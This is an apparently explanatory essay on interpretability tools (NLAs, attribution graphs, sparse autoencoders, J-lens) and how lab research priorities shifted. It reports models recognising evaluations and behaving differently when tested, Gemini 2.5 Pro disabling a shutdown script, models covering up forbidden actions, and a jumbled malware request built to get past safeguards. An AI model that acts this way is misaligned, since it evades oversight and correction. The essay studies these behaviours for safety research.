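Anthropic's researchers advise reading explanations for themes rather than taking single ones at face value. They give more weight to a claim that recurs at several tokens, because recurring claims were more often true. They also checked each case study by another method. For example, the explanations for Opus 4.6's Russian replies led them to faulty training data.

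In one check, similar to an intervention test, the researchers took a case where Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit" and edited the NLA's explanation to be about a mouse. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then switched to rhymes such as "mouse" and "house" about half the time. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the model gave even ones because its instructions said even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made it give odd numbers much more often.

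This is good evidence that the edited text corresponds to something that affects the model's output. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but argue that the second experiment doesn't show that the NLA had found a belief about rewards, because adding the difference might work like adding an instruction to the prompt. They make a similar point about evaluation awareness. NLA readings fall when researchers make a test more realistic, but the readings would also fall if the NLA were detecting how artificial a prompt looks rather than whether the model believes it is in a test.

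In a system card, a developer can check a few striking transcripts by other means, but it can't check every explanation behind a statistic, such as the share of turns in which Claude Mythos Preview seemed aware of a test. Such a statistic therefore rests partly on explanations that nobody has corroborated.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims directly. They added a short final stage of training that rewarded claims a language model could confirm from the text and penalised those it could refute. The explanations became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other measures. When they applied this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges.

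The judge could check only claims about the text, though, because nobody knew whether the NLA's claims about the model's intentions were right. This kind of training might make both kinds of claims more accurate, or it might just remove the obvious errors that give readers a reason to be careful.

Dingeto instead proposes training the model under study to keep chosen information where a simple probe can read it. Researchers can then use the probe to check the verbalizer's explanations. In a small language model, this worked with little loss of performance, and the probe still caught false claims that had been edited to score well on reconstruction. But someone has to choose the information in advance, and only the developer can train the model.

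Anthropic's public language is less careful than its research paper. Its summary for general readers includes a section called "Understanding what Claude thinks but doesn't say". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who takes such phrases literally will treat an explanation as testimony, or the absence of an incriminating explanation as proof of innocence.

Anthropic has done more than most developers to let outsiders check the method. It released its training code, along with trained NLAs for several open models, and worked with Neuronpedia, a website for exploring interpretability results, so people can try the NLAs in a browser. The tests by Dingeto and Denamganaï both used released NLAs, and Dingeto's appeared within about two months.

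However, these checks tested the method on small models. The NLAs for Claude may be more accurate, since the one for Anthropic's largest model did best on four of five measures in the company's tests, but outsiders can't run these NLAs. Outsiders also can't reproduce some of the behaviour the NLAs explain. When Anthropic's researchers tried the odd-number experiment through the public version of Opus 4.6, they couldn't reproduce the model's original behaviour, let alone the effect of editing its explanation.

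## Do attribution graphs show how the model computes?

An NLA explanation describes an activation at one point in a text. It doesn't show how the model arrived at that activation or what the model does with it next, and some safety claims depend on those steps. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator, Anthropic's researchers used an attribution graph to check whether the model had already worked out the sum itself. An attribution graph shows which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt.

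Anthropic published its version of the attribution graph method in March 2025, and outside researchers have since rebuilt it for several open models. The graphs describe a simplified copy of a model, so they show how the model computes only if the copy works the same way.

### From transcoder to graph

Language models consist mainly of attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which process the information at each token. An SAE can describe the activations on either side of an MLP, but not the calculation inside it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) proposes describing that calculation with a transcoder, which receives the MLP's input and learns to imitate the MLP's output using only a few active entries at a time. Researchers usually call these entries features, but like an SAE's latents, they may not match anything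 in the model.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer's MLP and of every later one. At layer n, an encoder E turns the input x into a list of feature activations a, and decoders D combine the features found so far into an estimate ŷ of the MLP's output:

aₙ = JumpReLU(Eₙxₙ)

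ŷₙ = D₁→ₙa₁ + D₂→ₙa₂ + … + Dₙ→ₙaₙ

Training reduces the error in ŷ at every layer and penalises active features. The researchers then replace all the model's MLPs with the transcoder, which gives them the replacement model. This is a rough copy. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. (The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or found very easy.)

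To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the copy by adding, at each MLP, the difference between the real output and the transcoder's estimate. This difference appears in the graph as an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token draws on the others) and the factors that rescale activations between layers at their values from the real model's run. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the model because it is built to, so the match is not evidence that the two work alike.

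With those parts frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of a source s to a target t is the weight of the edge between them:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a is the source's activation and w is the strength of the connection, so a feature with an activation of 3 and a connection strength of 2 contributes 6. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which removes roughly nine nodes in ten. They then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. They describe the pruning thresholds as arbitrary and the grouping as somewhat subjective.

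The last step is to test the graph on the real model. If the graph shows that one group of features activates another, suppressing the first group should weaken the second and change the output accordingly.

### Measuring what a graph leaves unexplained

Nobody can interpret an error node, and it has no inputs, so any path traced back to one ends there. Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of all influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's inputs that comes from something other than an error node, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

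Consider a graph with four nodes: a token, an error node, a feature and the output. The token contributes 4 to the feature and the error node contributes −1, so the feature's activation is 3. Its connection to the output has a strength of 2, so it contributes 6 there. The token also contributes 3 directly to the output, and the error node contributes 1. The scores ignore minus signs and convert each node's inputs into shares:

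| Receiving node | From the token | From the error node | From the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Output | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The token's total influence on the output is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.78, counting both the direct path and the path through the feature. The error node's total influence is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22. These add up to 1, so the replacement score is 0.78.

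For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature has a weight of 0.6, its influence on the output:

(1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.86

Completeness is higher because it counts the edge from the feature to the output, even though part of the feature's own input is unexplained. Pruning lowers both scores. If a researcher removed the feature, its contribution of 6 would count as error, and both scores would fall to 0.3.

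On one of Anthropic's sample prompts, the graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, which each imitate a single MLP, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

### Recall, arithmetic and rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model. Both this paper and *Circuit Tracing* were written entirely by people working at Anthropic.

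The simplest claim is that the model recalls some facts in several steps. The model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

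For 36 + 59, the graph showed two paths. One estimated the answer, and the other found its last digit, partly through a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described carrying the one, as taught in school, which was a wrong account of its own reasoning if the graph is right.

The interventions on this sum mostly supported the graph. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning. Ameisen and colleagues warn against overinterpreting such results.

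The most striking claim is that the model plans rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Steering these features changed the last word only when the researchers did so at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In 25 other poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time.

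Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack the relevant features. They say graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Those cases are enough to show that a mechanism can occur, but an auditor may have to explain one particular worrying answer, and a graph may not give enough insight into it.

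### What Anthropic said the graphs miss

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't show why the model attends to one token and not another. For example, in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model chose "B" because a feature marked that option as correct. It did not show the more interesting step, which was how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

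Error nodes can hide just as much. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, with the letters jumbled to get past its safeguards. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal. Graphs also include only active features by default. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which familiar names suppress. To explain why the model invented an answer, researchers may need to add those inactive features to the graph themselves and find out what suppressed them.

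Successful interventions are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, and B activating C. Suppressing A in the model is almost certain to weaken B, because the experiment uses the same frozen attention patterns and the same connections as the graph. Only the effects on C and on the output are a real test of the graph. The researchers usually picked the range of layers in which an intervention had the largest effect, and they often had to push feature activations well below zero to change the answer.

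In a broader test across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. They also disturbed the model and its corrected copy in the same way. One layer later, the two had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers, so a short path in a graph is more credible than a long one.

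### Replications on open models

The main open library for making attribution graphs is not fully independent of Anthropic. The company says Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as part of its fellowship programme, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. EleutherAI wrote a separate library, and Goodfire built its own version for internal use.

In a 2025 review on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that these replications reproduced many of the original findings. Lindsey and Ameisen had led the original work, and the review team came from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, so the review is better described as a joint project than as an outside check. As in the original work, the Dallas prompt activated Texas features before Austin ones on Gemma 2 2B, alongside a shortcut. In many other cases, however, error nodes blocked the important paths.

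Goodfire's test is especially useful because Hanna and colleagues had already worked out the mechanism by other methods. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 has to continue with a number above 11. Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder found readable features that helped with the task, but they suggested a rather different mechanism. Some were active only for starting years close to 11. Others promoted large numbers whatever the year, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The review attributes the narrow features to the way the transcoder's training rewards sparsity. Someone who saw only this graph might conclude that GPT-2 relies on a collection of special cases, when part of that impression comes from the tool.

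Groups with no Anthropic authors have also rebuilt the method. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, trained cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They had to write much of the training software because Anthropic doesn't release its own. Their graphs had replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95, which shows that outsiders can make graphs that do well on Anthropic's measures.

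*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Illinois, extended the method to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text. But the researchers ran their interventions on a copy of the model with transcoders in place of the MLPs. Those experiments can show that a graph describes the copy correctly, but not that the copy matches the original model.

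In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) ran a stronger test of multi-step recall, using the real Gemma 2 2B without freezing attention. Birardi works at Orma Lab, and Paulo, of EleutherAI, also contributed to the Neuronpedia review. They wrote a program that groups a graph's features by how they respond to related prompts. For each pair of US states, they suppressed the feature groups for the first and amplified those for the second, then checked whether the model named the second state's capital. It did so for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% when they used random sets of features matched in number and layer.

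The groups contain information that the model can use, and the result doesn't depend on one hand-picked prompt. Success varied by topic. Swapping the author of a book worked for 77.8% of pairs, but swapping a painter's first name worked for only 18.9%. Birardi and Paulo counted a swap as successful if it worked with any combination of the city, state and capital features. A swap could therefore succeed by changing the answer directly, so the overall rate doesn't show how often the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

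### Circuits that skip steps

An attribution graph can have high scores and still leave out a step that the model takes. Ameisen and colleagues gave an example in their original paper. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into a few early features. This made the graph much easier to read, but if the model contains the chain, the graph is unfaithful.

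*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that training encourages such omissions. The researchers built a toy network whose workings they knew. It takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer compares each pair, and the second combines the results. The cross-layer transcoder learned to reproduce both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly, so a graph made from it would show one step where the network takes two.

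The sparsity penalty explains why. It depends on how active a feature is and on the combined length of its decoders. A feature that writes to one layer with a length of 1 adds about 1 to the penalty. Writing to a second layer with the same length raises the combined length only to √2, or about 1.41, whereas using a separate feature for the second layer would bring the total to 2. (Anthropic's penalty also flattens out for large values, which this example ignores.) Training therefore favours early features that also do later layers' work.

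Real models show signs of the same thing. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in a matching way did not have this imbalance. In the cross-layer graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence came from features in the first two layers. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

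The usual scores can rise when a transcoder skips steps in the model's computation. In the four-node example, suppose the transcoder left out the feature and attributed its contribution directly to the token. The output would then get 90% of its input from the token and 10% from the error node, so both scores would rise to 0.90 even though the graph would be less faithful. This may explain part of the cross-layer design's advantage in replacement score, since its paths are shorter, averaging 2.3 steps on one prompt against 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. The Neuronpedia review also found that a copy that imitates the model better doesn't always get a higher replacement score. Extra training brought a GPT-2 copy's predictions closer to the original's, but its replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

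One reader of the argument about skipped steps replied that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange, one of the researchers behind the argument, disagreed because two circuits can behave identically even on new inputs and still compute the answer differently. The reader's standard is probably enough for predicting what a model will do. But a developer may need to know whether a model refused a request because the request was harmful or because the model recognised a test. A graph that skips the step where these two explanations differ can't show which one is correct, even if it predicts the refusal accurately.

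Per-layer transcoders avoid this shortcut but can take others. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), Chris Olah of Anthropic made a toy model that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. A transcoder normally learned the right mechanism, but when one example made up about 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature just for that example, although the model treated that example like any other. A graph based on this transcoder would suggest that the model had memorised the example, when only the transcoder had.

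Olah mostly fixed the problem by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. The note presents this as a preliminary solution for toy problems only. Anthropic had therefore publicly described unfaithfulness before the conference paper appeared. The paper's main contribution was to show that the cross-layer design itself makes unfaithfulness more likely.

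### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if the transcoder isn't faulty, it may be impossible to tell which circuit is right. Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that several incompatible circuits can fit the same behaviour, a problem known as non-identifiability.

A simple example is a network that detects whether exactly one of two switches is on. It could check whether at least one is on and then rule out the case where both are. Or it could check for "only the first" and "only the second" separately, and output yes if either is true. The two methods give the same answer in all four cases, so no test of the output can distinguish them. Examining the network's internals may not show which method it uses either, because a large network can contain signals that fit both descriptions. This problem goes further than Mahale's finding that analysts reach different circuits when they choose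 different settings, because two analysts could use the same settings, reach explanations that pass every test and still disagree about the mechanism.

Attribution graphs have some protection against matching the model's answer through a different computation, because a transcoder has to reproduce the output of every MLP, not only the final answer. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms. Many produce the same sorted list, but two that had to match in memory after every operation would probably be the same algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders weaken this protection, since an early feature can supply a later layer's output without using the steps in between.

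Addition may be a case where two descriptions fit one behaviour. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs show lookup tables instead. The Neuronpedia review suggests that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures into separate features. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts largely agree, because their rough and exact paths resemble low- and high-precision versions of the trigonometric method. If so, the graphs make one compact rule look like a collection of special cases, though they aren't wrong about addition. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 36 and 59 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

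### Which claims outsiders have confirmed

The three main claims about Haiku have fared differently on open models:

| Claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku | Evidence from open models | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| It recalls facts in several steps | Gemma 2 2B also goes through Texas, with a shortcut alongside | Reproduced |
| It adds by combining rough and exact paths | Other methods found similar rules of thumb, but also a helix | Qualified |
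| It plans rhymes in advance | The Neuronpedia review describes rough rhyme features in small models, not planned words | Less certain |

Some of the evidence for the claim about addition doesn't depend on transcoders. Nikankin and colleagues had already studied individual neurons and found that language models add with a "bag of heuristics". The evidence on rhyme is more ambiguous. To find a rhyme for "bent", small models seemed to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". The review leaves open whether the models work this way or the transcoder split a single rhyme feature into several.

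Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tried to make the planning claim easier to disprove. According to Birardi and Paulo, the test requires features inside the model to predict the rhyming word before the model writes it, and to causally affect that word. The second requirement matters because a feature for "rabbit" might be active at the line break merely because "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it". Haiku's carrot poem met both requirements. This test didn't come entirely from outside either, since Ameisen led the original work and Hanna had been an Anthropic fellow.

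Evidence from open models can make a claim about Haiku more plausible, but only Anthropic can test it directly. The company published interactive versions of its graphs, so anyone can question a label or a grouping. But nobody outside the company can make a graph of Haiku for a new prompt, suppress a different set of features, or check how often planned words appear in poems that Anthropic didn't choose. The same limits apply to the graph for Opus 4.6 and the rigged calculator, and outsiders can't compare it with a graph from another transcoder to see whether the model still appears to work out the sum in advance.

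## Did outside criticism change what the laboratories do?

While outside researchers were finding faults in SAEs and attribution graphs, the laboratories that had promoted these tools changed direction. Google DeepMind and Anthropic moved away from trying to understand models completely, and OpenAI began training models that are easier to take apart. These changes were roughly what the critics wanted, but the critics may not have caused them, since the laboratories were also running their own tests and their newer models were creating problems nobody had faced before.

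Three kinds of evidence help show whether outside criticism changed what a laboratory did. The first is timing, since a criticism can't have caused a decision made before it. The second is whether the laboratory credited outsiders when it explained the change, though people sometimes give credit out of politeness or withhold it out of pride. The third is whether the laboratory's own results would have been enough to prompt the change, which is the most important and the hardest to judge from outside.

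### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results for SAEs, which the team had spent much of the previous year studying. They chose a practical task that should suit SAEs, detecting prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful. An ordinary linear probe can rely on any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe that reads only a few SAE latents is less able to do this, so the team expected it to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

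They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, using activations from Gemma 2 9B. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to harmful requests and put other harmful-looking text inside innocent instructions, such as a request to count the words in the text. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent instructions that had not appeared in training.

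The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAEs' reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the real activations, which shows that the SAEs had also lost some of the relevant information.

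SAEs did help in one way, as their latents showed that only the harmless examples included questions. A probe could therefore have succeeded by looking for question marks. The team removed this and similar clues before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues decided to stop prioritising basic research on SAEs, at least for a while, and to keep them as one tool among several. They called their own results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Similar results elsewhere, added to their own, persuaded them to change course. These included the work of Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, Wu and colleagues on steering, and a third study on making models forget dangerous knowledge. Laboratories rarely say so plainly that their internal evidence would not have been enough.

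But the outside evidence was not entirely independent of DeepMind. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who both signed the DeepMind report, also co-wrote the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which came out only a month earlier, so they would have known its results before publication. AxBench, the mostly Stanford study by Wu and colleagues, is a clearer example of outside criticism. The projects also ran in parallel, so the outside work made DeepMind more confident in a conclusion it was already reaching rather than revealing a problem it had missed.

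Some of these outsiders wanted SAEs to succeed. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which discusses the probing study, says "We really wanted SAEs to win!" and recounts several times when promising results misled the team until they found a stronger baseline and the advantage disappeared.

### The pragmatic turn

DeepMind announced a larger change on 1 December 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had stopped aiming for a near-complete account of how models work. It would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", which researchers can test on current models. For example, suppressing a current model's awareness that it is in a test is a proxy task for the real goal of stopping future models from realising this.

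The team also decided to try simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected it was confused, because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and accept the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

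Nanda gave two main reasons for the change in a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. One was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misalignment in tests because it recognised them, but when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a simple steering vector for test awareness, the rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than the simple vector. The other reason was the team's own experience with SAEs. Nanda felt they had learned little from them in the first half of 2024, when they were mainly trying to improve reconstruction. Both reasons came from work inside the industry, not from outside criticism.

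The written announcement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, gives outsiders more credit. In it, the team thanks people who had made the same points earlier, including Stephen Casper and Chris Potts, who work at universities, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. The acknowledgment is weaker evidence than the statement in March because it doesn't connect any particular argument to a decision. Still, DeepMind's work closely matched one of Casper's criticisms. In May 2024, he had complained that Anthropic hadn't shown that SAEs could compete with other methods, and less than a year later DeepMind published that kind of comparison.

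One commenter on the announcement, who had left interpretability off a list of important problems in 2021, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". If so, four years of general scepticism had little effect on the laboratory. It changed course after people compared SAEs with simple baselines and published the scores, which suggests that critics have more influence when they bring a measurement the laboratory can reproduce.

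### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic announced a similar change a year later, for different reasons. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly wanted to break models down into interpretable parts and describe how these produce behaviour. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

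Lindsey's reasons mostly concern the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As people learn less from what models write, they have more reason to inspect activations. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic increasingly needs to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

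These developments could explain the change even if nobody had published criticism of SAEs. They also give interpretability a larger role in safety, whereas the sceptics wanted a smaller one. DeepMind changed course partly because its methods had disappointed. Anthropic's stated concern is that other ways of monitoring models are getting worse.

Outsiders contributed by testing the models' behaviour. Lindsey cites Anthropic's investigation of an incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported. The institute gave the interpretability team a question to answer, though its staff hadn't examined any of the team's methods.

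The timing also suggests that Anthropic didn't simply follow DeepMind. In December 2025 the DeepMind team was already citing Lindsey's group as a good example of practical interpretability, and Lindsey had commented on a draft of its announcement. The two groups differed over proxy tasks. Lindsey found them useful for checking final results but not very helpful during the research, when Lindsey's group preferred to try many tools and follow its curiosity.

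Anthropic has not abandoned SAEs, despite outside criticism of them. In June 2026, researchers on its fellowship programme were still developing new kinds of SAE, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs as a valuable tool. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, went back to single neurons, which need no dictionary. They made comparisons of the kind critics had long asked for. Selected neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

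The neuron work also shows that timing can be misleading. Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, probably reached the idea separately, since experiments on the scale of Anthropic's usually take months. Only weeks before Anthropic's work, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Goodfire's Nick Cammarata, had argued that researchers could understand most neurons directly, so it could look as if an outside argument changed Anthropic's research.

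### OpenAI's changes of method

OpenAI has changed its methods twice. It began in 2023 by having GPT-4 write descriptions of neurons. Huang and colleagues soon criticised the descriptions, but OpenAI had already published low scores for most of them. By June 2024 it had moved on to SAEs and trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. It reported that replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions cut its performance to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power.

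An outside critic made much the same point that year. Bushnaq (2024), then at Apollo Research, estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs into a model usually made it perform like one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Bushnaq thought many people hadn't noticed because papers reported the damage on a misleading scale. A language model's prediction error, or loss, gets harder to reduce as it falls. An SAE that adds 0.5 to a loss of 1.5 therefore does much more damage than one that adds 0.5 to a loss of 4.5.

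Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on SAEs, replied "Basically agree" and already favoured measuring the damage in computing power. The criticism was sound, but it could hardly have changed his mind, since he held the same view.

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues trained small models to be less tangled from the start, instead of using an SAE to untangle a finished model. They forced nearly all of the weights to be zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections for a researcher to follow. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the matching quotation mark, they found circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality. But their models need far more computing power than ordinary ones of the same ability, so the method can't yet explain the models people actually use.

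This approach avoids a problem that outside researchers have stressed, that an SAE's latents may not be features of the model. OpenAI may have been responding to critics, but it already had reason to look for a better method because of its own measurements. It also kept using SAEs. In 2025 its researchers used one to find a "toxic persona" feature in models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training on bad examples. Of the three laboratories, OpenAI offers the least public evidence that outsiders influenced its choice of methods.

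### The J-lens and the R-lens

The best-documented influence is on a much smaller scale. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say. If h is the activation, the list comes from

word scores = U J h

J is a matrix (a table of numbers) that estimates how small changes in h affect the model's final layer, averaged over many texts. U is the model's own last step, which turns the final layer into a score for every word. The J-lens therefore replaces all the layers after h with one simple calculation.

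Researchers estimate J by working backwards through those layers, and errors can build up on the way. Readouts from early layers, which have the most layers to pass through, often consisted of meaningless fragments. *R-lens*, a post on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, introduced a correction that treats some of the model's more complicated steps as constant during the backward calculation. The correction doesn't change how the model runs and adds almost no computation.

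The researchers who developed the R-lens tested it on prompts with a known but unstated intermediate step. For instance, a model asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated should first identify the country as Japan. The R-lens detected "Japan" at the second layer, and the J-lens detected it at the fourteenth. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models but did better in all the others, especially the largest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On 30 such questions, removing the R-lens direction for the unstated word generally reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction did, which suggests that the R-lens also better identified what the models used to answer.

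In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. They said it incorporated the improvement from the R-lens. Their main addition was to sort activations into groups and estimate a separate J for each, which let them discard groups that gave poor results. In their tests, the J++ lens found the unspoken steps more reliably than either earlier lens.

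This case satisfies all three tests fairly well. The R-lens came first, the Anthropic team credited it, and the borrowed part had an identifiable source. Anthropic's note names the post but not its writers, so the credit alone doesn't establish how independent they were. The writers discuss the J-lens as other people's work, which suggests they were at least outside the team that invented it.

The correction also matters for safety claims. Someone who saw only noise from the J-lens in early layers could have concluded that those layers don't contain concepts a model could put into words. The R-lens found concepts there that the J-lens had missed. On the word "Verona", for example, the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around the fifth layer, while the J-lens ranked "Italy" below a thousand other words.

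A less constructive criticism had no visible effect. *J-Lens*, another LessWrong post, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, in which an older and simpler lens did better at all 11 layers tested. The experiment used only 30 texts, compared with Anthropic's roughly 1,000, though increasing the number to 150 barely changed the result. Ayonrinde and Lindsey don't mention the post in their note. One small test on an old model gave them little reason to change their method, but a laboratory also finds it easier to adopt a suggested improvement than to respond to a claim that its method doesn't work.

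Some of the best-placed critics work for other laboratories. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* assesses the paper that introduced the J-lens, and its reviewer wants to use the J-lens to audit Google's Gemini models. The reviewer expects it to be moderately useful for suggesting ideas, but also to produce many false positives and miss some important things. A competitor has the skill to spot mistakes and a practical reason to want to know about them, although it shares the industry's interest in having these methods accepted.

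### Critics who later worked with the laboratories

Several outside researchers later co-authored laboratories' publications. Joshua Engels was at MIT when the critical study of SAE probing came out in February 2025, and by December was the second author of DeepMind's announcement of its pragmatic approach. Bilal Chughtai, who also signed the announcement, had been at Apollo Research in January 2025, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Subhash Kantamneni, who led the probing study with Engels, was the second author of Anthropic's 2026 paper on NLAs. Co-authorship doesn't prove that Kantamneni became an Anthropic employee, but outsiders now need to check Kantamneni's work too.

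This is one way for criticism to change a laboratory. A researcher who has seen an SAE's advantage disappear in comparison with a better baseline will probably insist on good baselines in the next project, and can do so before publication. Inside a laboratory, that researcher can also work on closed models. These careers are also mildly reassuring about incentives, since a prominent negative result evidently didn't stop its lead authors from working with large developers. But DeepMind staff had helped write up that result and agreed with it, so a critic who embarrassed a laboratory might be treated differently.

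The drawback of this hiring is that somebody else has to do the outside checking. Kantamneni can criticise NLAs as an author, but readers can't count that as independent confirmation. If the laboratories regularly recruit the people best at finding faults in their methods, their internal standards may rise, but fewer experienced critics may remain outside. Three careers are too few to show that this is happening across the field.

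When a laboratory hires a critic and later expresses similar views, it is also harder to tell whether the critic persuaded it or it already agreed. DeepMind had published its negative results on SAEs by March 2025, before Engels joined the team later that year, so its scepticism about SAEs, at least, did not result from hiring Engels.

### Whether the retreat is premature

Some researchers think the laboratories drew the wrong conclusion. Gao's reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, appeared within days of DeepMind's announcement and argues that full understanding is still a viable goal. One of Gao's reasons is that a scheming model and an honest one may act alike in every test, so only studying their mechanisms could tell them apart. Gao compares studying mechanisms to using a debugger to find a program's fault instead of guessing from its output.

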